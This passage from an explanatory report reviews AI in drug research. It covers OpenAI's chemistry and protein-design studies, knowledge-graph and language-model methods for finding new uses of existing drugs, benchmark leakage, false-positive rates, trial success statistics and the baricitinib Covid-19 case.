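LifeSciBench does not establish that Rosalind was the best model available for such work. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, notes that OpenAI compared it with models from Google and xAI but not Anthropic. OpenAI cautions that a good score does not directly measure effects on research, since real projects involve changing plans as new evidence arrives. In September 2026 the company ended Rosalind's trial period and opened the model to approved organisations worldwide.

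### A better reaction for making drug molecules

OpenAI moved from biology into drug chemistry in June 2026. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with Molecule.one, a company whose AI system, Maria, controls an automated chemistry laboratory. The goal was to improve one of several reactions that chemists use to build medicines.

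GPT-5.4 and its supporting software generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the few highest-ranked proposals and chose four to test. The most successful concerned a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen, forming a bond found in many drugs. The reaction often produces little of the desired product with one useful class of starting materials. GPT-5.4 suggested that a mild oxidant might help, which surprised the chemists.

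Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. The average yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction makes, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, which may matter more to a chemist who needs only enough of a molecule to test. Chemists then repeated 14 combinations by hand at a larger scale, and 11 improved, eight by more than a factor of two.

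These results are more convincing than a single record from a screen because the effect appeared across many combinations and mostly held when the scale changed. An outside laboratory still needed to reproduce them. Of the other three proposals, two also worked in Maria's laboratory and one failed.

OpenAI calls the system "near-autonomous". People wrote the prompts that steered it, chose the proposals, corrected some of the plans and prepared the materials. Their biggest correction was to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the chemicals being tested. The project took three months.

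### Designing proteins

OpenAI's newest results are from 24 November 2026. *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. Researchers usually use specialised AI models for this.

The main laboratory test involved minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 designed their three-dimensional shapes for five targets of medical interest, and OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested the proteins. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of 322 candidates, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. Eighteen of those hits were for one target, while another target had only one.

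The 10.9% success rate is for the whole system, not GPT-6.2 alone. A specialised model proposed the chemical sequence for each shape, and others helped choose which candidates to make. The original study of RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model, reported higher success rates, but such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter their designs before testing and on what they count as attachment.

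In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself for existing shapes. Success ranged from 75 of 88 attempts for one target to 8 of 59 for another. The model could have memorized some published proteins during training, so its results on three unpublished shapes are more informative. For those, 14 of 107 designs worked. It also redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of 182 new versions still bound. The rate was high partly because the starting antibodies already worked, which made the task easier.

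OpenAI's models remain clearly weak at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26, OpenAI's best internal model 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 0.93, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. The article also cites a report in *Nature* that some scientists doubt how far the models understand the physics and chemistry of proteins. OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it trained them on, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models understand proteins or are recalling their training data.

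Even so, this is rapid progress. Less than a year after GPT-5 improved a way of copying DNA, a general OpenAI model helped design proteins that attached to medically important targets.

### How far this is from a working drug

A protein that attaches to its target may still not have the desired effect on the disease, and the body may destroy it or react badly to it.

The laboratory studies also had fast, clear feedback, which drug development mostly lacks. GPT-5 could try 44 ways of assembling DNA because each round took a day or two and cost little. The Ginkgo system could test tens of thousands of recipes. Nobody can test 44 versions of a drug in patients and feed the best result into the next prompt. Trials are slow, patients vary far more than laboratory samples do, and a drug can succeed on an early measure, such as shrinking a tumour, without helping people live longer.

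AI models may still save a lot of time before trials begin. OpenAI argues that better early choices, such as picking the right target, improve everything that follows. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, because none followed a drug candidate through to testing in patients.

Some of the results would also matter less to a company working on old drugs. The molecules already exist, so the company may not need better reactions or new protein designs. It would depend more on reading trial records, biological data and medical papers well enough to match a drug with a disease. LifeSciBench comes closer to testing this than the laboratory studies do, but its tasks do not involve giving the drug to patients. The chemistry and protein results would be more useful if Wang is right that TechCrunch misdescribed his company, and if the company plans to design new drugs.

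However, not all of these projects would count as Wang's own experience. He is named on the cloning study and FrontierScience. The Ginkgo paper does not list him as an author, and OpenAI credits LifeSciBench and the chemistry study only to the company.

### Precautions against misuse

A model that can fix a failing laboratory procedure could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI therefore limited GPT-5's task in the cloning study and used a harmless system, a standard gene for a glowing protein in a common laboratory setup. It used the results to help assess biological risks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models.

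The precautions described for the chemistry project were more specific than those for the Ginkgo study. The chemistry work involved no toxins or chemical weapons, and human chemists chose which proposals to test, reviewed the plans and kept control of the equipment. OpenAI also says that the model had been through relevant evaluations with the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that the system was designed to refuse harmful requests. The Ginkgo announcement included a promise of safeguards for models and the systems around them but did not describe any.

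OpenAI controls GPT-Rosalind mainly by limiting who can use it. Organisations must apply, show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, and restrict the model to approved staff in secure systems. In May 2026, the company also launched a programme for defensive uses of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company will pay for trusted developers to use Rosalind for work such as modelling epidemics and preparing for pandemics.

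These access rules do not cover GPT-5, the model that did the cloning work. OpenAI released it to the public in August 2025, four months before publishing the study. As general models become better at biology, restricting access to a specialised one gives less protection, and safety depends more on whether the general models reliably refuse dangerous requests.

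## How can AI find a new use for an existing drug?

Wang has not said how his company would look for drugs. Many research groups already use AI to look for new uses for existing drugs. If the disputed description of his company is right, these groups' published methods are the best available guide to what it might do.

So far, people have found most new uses by luck. Pfizer developed sildenafil for high blood pressure and chest pain. It failed in trials, but it unexpectedly improved erections and became Viagra (Zielińska, Fornalik and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in drug research and development*). About 30% of US-approved drugs later gain at least one more approved use (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024, *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*).

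AI could make the search systematic. ARPA-H's *MATRIX*, a US government project, starts from about 3,000 approved drugs and 9,000 diseases that lack a treatment. That makes 27 million possible pairs, not counting the failed drugs.

### Filling in missing links

A knowledge graph stores medical facts as labelled links between things, such as "minoxidil treats hair loss" or "this drug blocks that protein". An undiscovered use for a drug is a "treats" link missing from the graph. A search of one such graph pointed to baricitinib, an arthritis drug that doctors later used against Covid-19.

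The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers combine curated databases with facts that software has extracted from papers, and merge the different names for each drug, gene and disease.
2. A model gives every item in the graph a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Training adjusts the numbers until real links score higher than false ones, which researchers typically make by swapping a random drug or disease into a real link.
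4. The model scores the missing "treats" links and ranks them.

One of the simplest scoring rules, DistMult, dates from 2014:

*s* = Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

Here *h* is the disease's list of numbers, *r* is the list for the relation "treats", and *t* is the drug's list. The rule multiplies the three numbers in each position and adds up the results. Suppose the disease is (1, 0.5) and "treats" is (1, 2):

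| Drug | Its numbers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 1×1×0.9 + 0.5×2×0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.4, 0.8) | 1×1×0.4 + 0.5×2×0.8 | 1.2 |
| C | (0.2, 0.3) | 1×1×0.2 + 0.5×2×0.3 | 0.5 |

Drug B ranks first, with a score of 1.2. The score only ranks the drugs against each other and is not a probability. Real embeddings are much longer, often with hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for.

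In the same example, suppose A is the known treatment and B is a random drug that the researchers swapped in to make a false link. A common training penalty is max(0, γ + *s*(false) − *s*(true)), where γ is the lead that a true link should have. If γ is 1, B scores 1.2 and A scores 1.0, the penalty is 1 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, so training raises A's score and lowers B's until A leads by at least 1. But if B is an undiscovered treatment for the disease, training wrongly lowers its score. Graphs rarely record that a drug does not work, so this problem is hard to avoid.

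More elaborate models, called graph neural networks, build each item's numbers partly from those of its neighbours. After one round of this, a drug's numbers reflect the proteins it acts on. After two, they also reflect the diseases those proteins are involved in, so the model can link a drug to a disease even when no single source mentions both.

### Diseases with no treatment at all

A model can do well at predicting new uses for drugs by copying the drugs used for similar diseases. For example, doctors use the same antidepressants for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A model that has seen the link to depression can guess the link to obsessive-compulsive disorder because the two diseases look alike in the graph, without having learned much about how the drugs work. This shortcut fails when neither the disease nor its close relatives have a known drug.

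Work on these untreated diseases largely starts from TxGNN, a model from Huang and colleagues. Its graph covers 7,957 drugs, including some still in trials, and 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. TxGNN gives each disease a signature based on its neighbours in the graph, such as the genes involved. For an untreated disease, it finds others with similar signatures and blends their numbers into the disease's own, giving more weight to closer matches. It can then score drugs as usual. It also predicts which drugs would harm people with a given disease.

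To test this, Huang and colleagues chose a set of diseases and hid all their treatments during training. TxGNN was 19% more accurate at picking out the hidden treatments than the best of eight other methods. In a harder test, they hid the treatments for a whole family of related diseases at a time, such as all the anaemias, along with some other facts about those diseases. TxGNN still came first in all nine families, though its lead ranged from 0.5% to 59%. Its advantage is mostly where treatments are missing, since it led by only about 4% on the ordinary test, in which each disease kept some of its known drugs.

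TxGNN also shows the chain of links behind each prediction. The links it marked as important, about 15% of the total, were enough to reproduce nearly all of its accuracy, so the chains seem to reflect what the model uses. They help a scientist decide whether a suggestion deserves an experiment, although a plausible chain of known facts can still lead to a drug that doesn't work.

TxGNN has a more basic limitation for failed drugs. *MolBioKG* (2026), which describes a newer system, points out that TxGNN can rank only the drugs on its fixed list. A compound that a company shelved years ago may well not be on that list, which would be a serious gap for a business that revives discarded candidates, as Biossil does. The newer system is designed to place a new molecule in the graph by finding known drugs with a similar chemical structure.

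### Matching gene activity

Researchers can also ignore the graph and compare what a disease and a drug do to cells. A disease usually makes some genes more active than normal and others less active. Researchers measure this pattern in diseased tissue, then search a library of measurements from cells treated with different drugs. They look for a drug with the opposite effect.

Suppose a disease raises the activity of genes 1 and 2 and lowers that of gene 3. A drug that does the opposite, lowering 1 and 2 and raising 3, would be a candidate. Real comparisons involve hundreds or thousands of genes and must also account for dose, since a drug may do little at the concentration that patients can tolerate.

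Researchers can use this method without knowing how a drug works, and they can use it on an abandoned compound if somebody still has a sample. But some changes in gene activity are a response to the damage from a disease rather than its cause, and reversing them may not help the patient. The measurements also come from cells in a dish, and LINCS, a widely used library, relies mostly on cancer cells, so it is less informative about other diseases.

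### Having language models read the literature

A lot of medical knowledge is in papers, trial reports and doctors' notes rather than in databases. Text-mining software can go through more than 30 million articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Zielińska and colleagues report that the best systems are over 99% accurate at identifying articles about how drugs act on their targets. Judging whether those articles are right is harder.

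Large language models can go further and propose a use. OpenAI's *A new playbook for drug repurposing* (2026) describes how Oral Alpan, an immunologist in Virginia, used GPT-5 Pro to look for new uses of approved drugs. He started from one patient with severe eczema and a rare gut reaction to wheat, who began taking the drug dupilumab. GPT-5 Pro helped him turn what he saw in this patient into testable hypotheses. Axios reported in April 2026 that OpenAI later cited this ability in arguing for a larger role for AI in the life sciences. The example is encouraging, but it is one doctor's experience, reported by the company that sells the model, and it does not show how often such hypotheses are wrong.

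Even small language models contain a fair amount of information about drugs. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on which of two compounds belonged to a given class, and four were right 86% to 92% of the time. But a language model can also produce a convincing mechanism that is false. A graph doesn't generate false mechanisms, but it is limited to facts that somebody has recorded, so several groups have tried to combine graphs with language models.

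*DrugReason* (2026) describes one such system, which trains small language models on explanations written by a larger model and gives them chains of links from a graph. Given only the names of a drug and a disease, one of the small models correctly labelled the relationship between them 43% of the time. The full system raised this to 68%.

### A system that combines all three

DrugKLM, from researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and elsewhere, combines a graph, a language model and gene activity data (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization*). Two graph models each propose 100 drugs for a disease. One uses only the graph's links, and the other gives more weight to links that many papers support. Separately, a language model lists the biological processes behind the disease and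 suggests up to 50 drugs that act on each process.

DrugKLM then collects evidence on each candidate drug, including its official label, passages from papers and its effect on gene activity. The language model weighs the evidence for and against the drug and scores it from 0 to 100.

To test the first stage, the researchers checked how many of 1,145 established drug uses, across 91 diseases, each method could recover:

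| Method | Known uses recovered |
|---|---|
| Language model, single prompt | 14% |
| Language model, processes first and then drugs | 60% |
| Graph links only | 57% |
| Graph links weighted by published papers | 62% |
| Both graph models | 68% |
| Graph models and language model together | 81% |

The jump from 14% to 60% is striking, since the language model was the same. Asking it to work out the biology first probably helped, but this also produced longer lists of drugs, which may have raised the score too. The 81% has the same weakness, because merging lists can only increase the number of known uses on them. The test did not penalise a method for also listing drugs that don't work. These are also established treatments, so the language model's training data very likely covered many of them.

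The researchers also compared DrugKLM with TxGNN, which they had to query through its website, on 13 of the diseases. DrugKLM recovered 78% of the known uses and TxGNN recovered 61%. Ten of the 13 diseases were heavily studied cancers, whereas TxGNN is mainly meant to help with less-studied diseases.

A more ambitious test compared the scores with patient survival. For 12 cancers, the researchers checked whether patients lived longer if their tumours' gene activity resembled the pattern that a drug produces in cells. Higher DrugKLM scores were associated with better survival, but the correlation was only −0.149 (negative because the comparison used the risk of death), which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in rankings. TxGNN's scores showed no significant relationship with survival. The patients had not necessarily taken any of the drugs, so even a strong correlation would have been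 indirect evidence.

DrugKLM's most interesting suggestion was atovaquone, a drug for parasitic infections, as a treatment for melanoma. Atovaquone blocks part of the machinery that cells use to produce energy. In existing data, melanoma patients whose tumours had low activity in the relevant genes had a death rate about 44% lower than the others. Wei, Day and colleagues treated low activity as a stand-in for taking the drug. That is a reasonable way to choose an experiment, but tumours with naturally low activity may differ in many other ways. The researchers say that experiments in cells or animals are essential.

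### More data or a bigger model?

A company in this field has to decide whether to spend its money on data or on models. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (Abo-Dahab, Hernandez and Arechiga Duran, March 2026) provides some evidence on this choice. The researchers built a fairly small graph of 3,127 approved drugs, 1,156 proteins and 1,065 indications. They trained models on links dated up to 2022 and tested them on links from 2023 to 2025, which is closer to real prediction than testing on randomly hidden facts.

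However, the researchers split only the links between drugs and proteins by date. They divided the links between drugs and indications at random because the indications had no reliable dates, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. The drug–protein results are therefore more trustworthy, but they bear less directly on what a drug can treat.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the main model's score for predicting drug–protein links rose from 0.43 with a quarter of the training data to 0.56 with all of it, and was still rising. Making the model bigger also raised the score, but only up to about 2.4 million adjustable numbers. A version four times that size scored slightly lower, at 0.53. The score also depended on the model's design. DistMult scored only 0.23, while a more elaborate network about as large as the biggest version of the main model scored 0.59, the best result in the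 study.

Abo-Dahab and colleagues conclude that the amount of data limits performance more than model size does. That seems right for this graph, although in their most direct comparison, a half-size model with all the data did only slightly better (0.52) than a full-size model with half the data (0.51). All these models are also far smaller than a language model, which brings in knowledge from outside the graph. But if the finding holds more widely, Wang's company could gain more from good data on old drugs than from a larger model.

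The researchers then looked for evidence supporting the best model's highest-ranked predictions and confirmed six of the top 14, or 43%. All six were established uses that were missing from the graph. They included dabigatran for blood clots in the lungs, which US regulators approved in 2014, and pantoprazole for stomach ulcers, which is standard practice. The result is some evidence that the model had learned real patterns, but none of the confirmed predictions was new to doctors, so the 43% doesn't measure how well the model forecasts new uses.

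The cut-off at 14 also raises the share of confirmed uses, because the sixth was in 14th place. The next one that the researchers list is in 22nd place, so a top 20 would apparently have included only six, or 30%. The one in 22nd place is etrasimod for eczema, a truly new idea that a company had tested in a Phase 2 trial, but the drug missed the trial's main goal.

The study's model needed examples of drugs that don't work, so the researchers used about 24,600 pairs in which an approved drug had reached trials for a disease but had not gained approval for it. Trials end for many reasons, including a lack of money, so a model trained this way learns to reject the sort of pair that a company trying to rescue drugs might want to revive.

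### When the answer leaks into the test

If a fact from the test is also in the training data, a model can score well by memorizing it. Researchers call this leakage, and it is easy to cause in a knowledge graph. The training set may contain "A interacts with B" while the test set contains "B interacts with A." *VitaGraph* found such reversed duplicates in a widely used drug graph, along with identical facts filed under different names. Drugs can also appear twice. *KG-bench* (Wei, Sasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sildenafil and sildenafil citrate, which have the same active ingredient. A model can use training data about one to answer test questions about the other.

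Even after duplicates are removed, a test can still be too similar to the training data. *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage* (Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on treatments for rare diseases from Orphanet, a separate specialist database. The models did substantially worse than on facts drawn from their own graphs. Rare diseases have few links, so models have less data to use, yet these are the diseases for which people most want predictions.

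Language models make the problem harder because they may have read about a result the researchers thought they had hidden. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, dealt with this by rebuilding a knowledge graph as it stood at the end of each year from 2020. They asked six openly available language models which drug targets would enter a first trial for a given disease in the following year, and compared results from before and after the models' training data ended.

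Without the graph, the models ranked a real target above a false one about three-quarters of the time, well above chance. That rate barely changed after their training data ended, so they were mostly not just remembering the trials. But a simple count of how often companies had already tested each target for related diseases did equally well. Adding the graph as it stood at the time made little difference.

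Adding the newest version of the graph raised the best models' scores to about 94%, but in most cases the evidence from the graph included the trial the models were supposed to predict. An investor looking at a model that "predicted" a successful drug should therefore ask when its data ended.

Siu and colleagues used fairly old models and asked them for a yes or no without any reasoning, so newer models might do better. They also had the models predict which ideas companies would test, not which ones would work.

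The success of that simple count suggests that the graph reflects how much attention each drug and protein has received, since researchers tend to study those that others have already studied. In the KG-Bench tests, predictions also leaned towards well-studied drugs and diseases. Brière and colleagues checked whether models were relying only on the number of links that each drug and disease had. They shuffled the treatment links while keeping those numbers the same, and found no evidence that the numbers alone explained the predictions. The models therefore seem to learn something more, but obscure drugs still start at a disadvantage, including many failed candidates that few people had reason to study after the trials ended.

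### Why most positive predictions are wrong

Even an accurate model will produce mostly false leads if real uses are rare. Suppose one drug–disease pair in 1,000 is real. A model has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the real pairs, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly rejects 95% of the false ones. Out of a million pairs:

- 1,000 are real, and the model flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are false, and the model flags 5% of them, which is 49,950.

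The model has flagged 50,900 pairs, of which 950 are real, so a positive result is right about 1.9% of the time. With a specificity of 99.9%, the model would flag only 999 false pairs, and about half of its positive results would be right. For a search like this, reducing false alarms helps far more than finding the last few real uses.

Nobody knows how many undiscovered uses exist, but known uses are much rarer than one in 1,000. TxGNN's graph contains 9,388 among nearly 136 million possible drug-disease pairs, or about one in 14,500. If undiscovered uses were equally rare, the same model's predictions would be correct about 0.13% of the time.

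Published tests often hide this by including far too many real pairs. KG-Bench compared six kinds of graph network and also tried a more realistic mix, with 100 false pairs for each real one. The network that did best on this mix had an F1 score of 0.28, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are real with the share of real pairs that the model flags. A model with that score might find 28% of the real uses and be wrong about 72% of the pairs it flags.

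Researchers follow up only some of the positives. They start at the top of the list, where the share of real uses should be higher, and people with medical knowledge throw out the bad ideas. Every Cure, an American nonprofit, for example, scores all drugs against all diseases. Its scientists and doctors reviewed the top 6,000 predictions in a year, and it had nine drug programmes running, according to Google Cloud's *Every Cure*, a page about one of Google's customers. Every Cure warns that its published scores indicate biological plausibility, "not repurposing potential".

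In an interview, *Every Cure turning old drugs into new hope*, the organisation describes a patient who had run out of options and received the drug its system ranked highest for his condition. By the time of the interview, he had been in remission for two years. One recovery can't establish how good the rankings are, but it is a good reason to test that drug in more people.

### What laboratory tests and patient records can add

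A second test can greatly improve the odds if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a laboratory experiment also has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of the 50,900 flagged pairs in the example, it would pass about 900 real ones and 2,500 false ones, raising the share of real uses from 1.9% to about 27%. A third independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 87%.

No experiment in cells is that good at predicting what happens in patients, and the experiments are rarely independent of the model. If the model's prediction and the experiment are both based on the assumption that a certain protein causes the disease, and it doesn't, both will be wrong about the same drugs. Experiments are better at ruling drugs out. A drug that has no effect on diseased cells, or that works only at a dose no patient could tolerate, is probably not worth a trial.

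Abo-Dahab and colleagues describe a case in which blocking the target protein was not enough to treat heart failure. Candoxatril blocked the protein neprilysin very effectively, but this caused a build-up of a hormone that cancelled out the benefit, and the drug failed. Omapatrilat blocked neprilysin and a second protein, but failed because it could cause dangerous swelling. A later medicine, Entresto, succeeded by combining a neprilysin blocker with a drug that blocks the hormone's effects. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to rescue failed drugs, because the original idea was sound but incomplete. Seeing what was missing required an understanding of the whole system, which a model that only matches drugs to proteins would not have provided.

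Patient records can show what a drug does in people before anyone pays for a new trial. Doctors often prescribe approved drugs for diseases not on the label, and many patients have a second illness that a drug might affect, as with Alpan's patient. Researchers can compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. Huang and colleagues found that many of TxGNN's new predictions matched prescriptions that doctors in a large health system were already writing. This suggests that the predictions are medically sensible, though doctors' prescribing is only weak evidence that a treatment works.

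Comparisons of patients' outcomes are stronger evidence, but they can still mislead. Patients who receive an unusual prescription may be sicker than average, because other treatments have failed, or healthier, because their doctors thought they could tolerate it. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

This kind of evidence mostly doesn't exist for failed drugs. A drug that never reached the market has no prescriptions to study, only trial results, which the company that ran the trials may never have published in full. Anyone who wanted to revive the drug would probably have to get both the data and the rights from that company.

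## What must a repurposed drug still prove?

A company that wants to sell an old drug for a new disease must show that the drug works against that disease. This normally takes randomised trials, which assign patients at random to get either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment. If the groups then do differently, the drug is the likely reason.

### What carries over from an approved drug

The maker of an approved drug already knows how to produce it in large, consistent batches and how the body absorbs and clears it. Thousands of people may have taken it. When a company seeks approval for a second use, the FDA often doesn't require the company to repeat the safety work, according to *Repurposing of Antimicrobial Agents for Cancer Therapy*, so trials can often start at Phase 2.

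But the safety record applies only to a certain dose, length of treatment and kind of patient. The new disease may need a higher dose or longer treatment, and a drug that is safe for two weeks may not be safe for 20 years. People with damaged kidneys or livers may clear the drug slowly, so an ordinary dose builds up in the body, and very sick patients often take other medicines that interact with it.

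A regulator may judge the same side effects differently when a drug is used for a different condition. Cancer patients may reasonably accept a risk of serious infection that would be unacceptable in a treatment for hair loss.

A repurposed drug must still be shown to work against the new disease. Success against a closely related disease is a reason to run that trial, but doesn't replace it.

### Why a failed candidate has more to prove

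A failed candidate has a much thinner safety record. If none of 30 volunteers in a Phase 1 trial had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be almost 10%. (At that rate, about one in 20 trials of this size would show no cases.) If none of 3,000 patients had it, the rate is probably below 0.1%. The owner may also have made only enough of the drug for small trials and never done the long animal studies that regulators want before a drug goes on sale.

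How much more a drug must prove depends on why its owner gave up on it. If it had no effect, researchers first need to find out whether it reached its target in the body. If it didn't, a higher dose or a better formulation might help. If it did, the idea behind the treatment was probably wrong for that disease, and the drug needs to be matched to a different disease.

Radiprodil is an example of the second kind. It failed a Phase 2 trial for nerve pain, and 15 years later a new version was heading to Phase 3, BioWorld reported in May 2025. Its developer, Grin Therapeutics, now aims to treat a rare childhood brain disorder in which mutations make the drug's target overactive, which is a specific reason to expect a different result.

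A candidate that harmed people needs a lower dose, patients who are less vulnerable to the harm, or a disease serious enough to justify it. Zielińska and colleagues recount how thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects, later became a cancer drug. It can still cause birth defects, so doctors prescribe it under strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Cancer patients have much more to gain from it than people who took it as a sedative.

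Drugs dropped for business reasons look like the best prospects, and their number is growing. Companies cut short roughly twice as many Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials in 2023 as in 2013, and a growing share of the late-stage ones stopped for commercial or strategic reasons, according to Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026*. But mediocre results can lead to a business decision, since a company that sees only a small benefit in Phase 2 may conclude that the drug would never sell. A buyer would want to see the data before believing that the science was sound.

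### How much of the risk remains

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives success rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, where each programme is one drug tested for one disease. To get the chance of approval, multiply the rates for the steps that remain:

- New drug, from Phase 1: 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 6.7%
- Old drug, from Phase 2: 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 14.1%

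The same calculation for 1,000 drugs of each kind looks like this:

| Step | Success rate | New drugs remaining | Old drugs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 | (skipped) |
| After Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 | 280 |
| After Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 | 154 |
| Approved | 91.8% | 67 | 141 |

Skipping Phase 1 roughly doubles a drug's chance of approval, but about 86% of repurposed drugs still fail, compared with 93% of new ones. Most of the risk lies in Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it helps patients.

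The 14.1% may also be too high. Phase 1 used to be mainly a safety check, and more than 75% of drugs passed it in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the decline to companies enrolling more patients in Phase 1, looking for early signs of benefit and dropping drugs that show none. So drugs that reach Phase 2 today have often passed a rough first test of whether they work, which an old drug skips when it goes straight to Phase 2 for a new disease.

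A drug's chance of approval also depends on the disease. For drugs entering Phase 1, it ranges from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory diseases, with neurology at 5.3% and cancer at 4.7%.

### Do repurposed drugs succeed more often?

Published sources disagree about whether repurposed drugs are approved more often than new ones. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review, cites reports that about 30% of repurposing projects end in approval, compared with about 10% for new drugs. It also cites others who found no advantage, usually because the drugs were safe but didn't work. Zielińska and colleagues say approval rates are "potentially three times higher", the same ratio as 30% to 10%.

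The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the success rates above. If repurposed drugs passed Phase 3 and regulatory review at the usual rates, 59% would have to pass Phase 2 to reach 30%, more than twice the normal rate.

Repurposed drugs had a lower overall success rate than drugs in general throughout 2001 to 2023, according to data from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. They were more likely to pass Phase 1, as expected, but less likely to pass Phases 2 and 3. One likely reason is that trying an old drug is cheap, so people test weaker ideas.

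Part of the disagreement arises because some figures measure repurposed drugs' share of approvals, not how often repurposing succeeds. According to an estimate cited in the systematic review, 30% to 40% of the drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in 2007–09 were repurposed. Suppose companies try to repurpose 100 old drugs and develop 300 new ones, and 10 of the old drugs and 20 of the new ones win approval. Repurposed drugs would then make up a third of approvals, even though only 10% of the attempts to repurpose a drug succeeded.

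The definition of "repurposed" varies too. The review includes drugs that were studied but never approved, which others would call "rescue". Some counts include new formulations of old drugs for much the same disease, and these are far more likely to succeed than an old drug tried on a new disease.

In the registry figures, a project counts as failed if no new trial has begun for more than two years. University researchers often test a cheap old drug without planning to apply for approval, so even a promising trial of theirs can be counted as a failure. The true success rate for a company that chooses carefully and intends to seek approval is probably higher than these figures, but nothing here supports assuming 30%.

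### Baricitinib for Covid-19

AI's best-known success in drug repurposing is baricitinib, Eli Lilly's pill for rheumatoid arthritis. BenevolentAI, a London company, proposed it as a Covid-19 treatment in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020.

BenevolentAI's researchers searched its knowledge graph for approved drugs that might stop the virus from entering lung cells. The search led to AAK1, a human protein that helps cells take in material from outside, including viruses. Of the 378 compounds in the graph that block AAK1, 47 were approved drugs and six blocked it strongly. Several of those six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib was easier to tolerate, and an ordinary dose seemed to put enough in the blood to affect AAK1. It also reduces inflammation, which the researchers thought might help.

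Trials of baricitinib for Covid-19 could start quickly because doctors already had the drug and knew a lot about its safety. But two serious safety questions remained. Baricitinib dampens the immune system, which could be dangerous during an infection. The trials also used 4 mg a day, while the FDA had approved only 2 mg for arthritis, partly because of concern about blood clots.

Three large randomised trials tested it:

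| Trial | Patients | Deaths within 28 days with baricitinib | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

ACTT-2, run by the US government, began in May 2020. All its patients received remdesivir, an antiviral repurposed after disappointing results against Ebola. Half also received baricitinib, and they recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for the others. Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, the median was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without it. The patients on baricitinib also had fewer new infections. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance.

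COV-BARRIER, Lilly's own trial, missed its main goal. Baricitinib did not clearly reduce the share of patients who got worse (27.8% against 30.5%), although fewer patients taking it died. A result like that needs confirmation, because a company can usually find something encouraging in a trial that missed its goal. RECOVERY, a British trial, confirmed the reduction in deaths. The benefit was smaller, but almost all the patients were already taking steroids, which also reduce inflammation. The RECOVERY researchers also combined the results of nine trials, with almost 12,000 patients in total, and found that baricitinib reduced deaths by about a fifth.

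The FDA allowed emergency use in November 2020 and gave full approval in May 2022, for adults in hospital who needed oxygen or help with breathing. Full approval came 27 months after BenevolentAI's letter, a speed few companies could repeat for another disease. Hospitals were full of eligible patients, governments paid for two of the three trials, and it took only 28 days to see who had survived.

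### What the AI contributed to baricitinib's success

BenevolentAI's graph let a small team narrow hundreds of compounds to one good candidate, baricitinib, within days, and publishing the suggestion helped get the drug into trials early. People guided the search throughout, and BenevolentAI later described the work as "expert-augmented".

It is less clear that the graph led to the right drug for the right reason. The search began with drugs that might block the virus, but baricitinib probably helped patients mostly by calming the immune system, since steroids, which also do that, help as well. In a Brazilian trial of 289 patients, 18.1% of those who took tofacitinib, a similar arthritis drug with little effect on AAK1, died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29.0% of those on placebo. Doctors might therefore have found baricitinib or a similar drug without AI.

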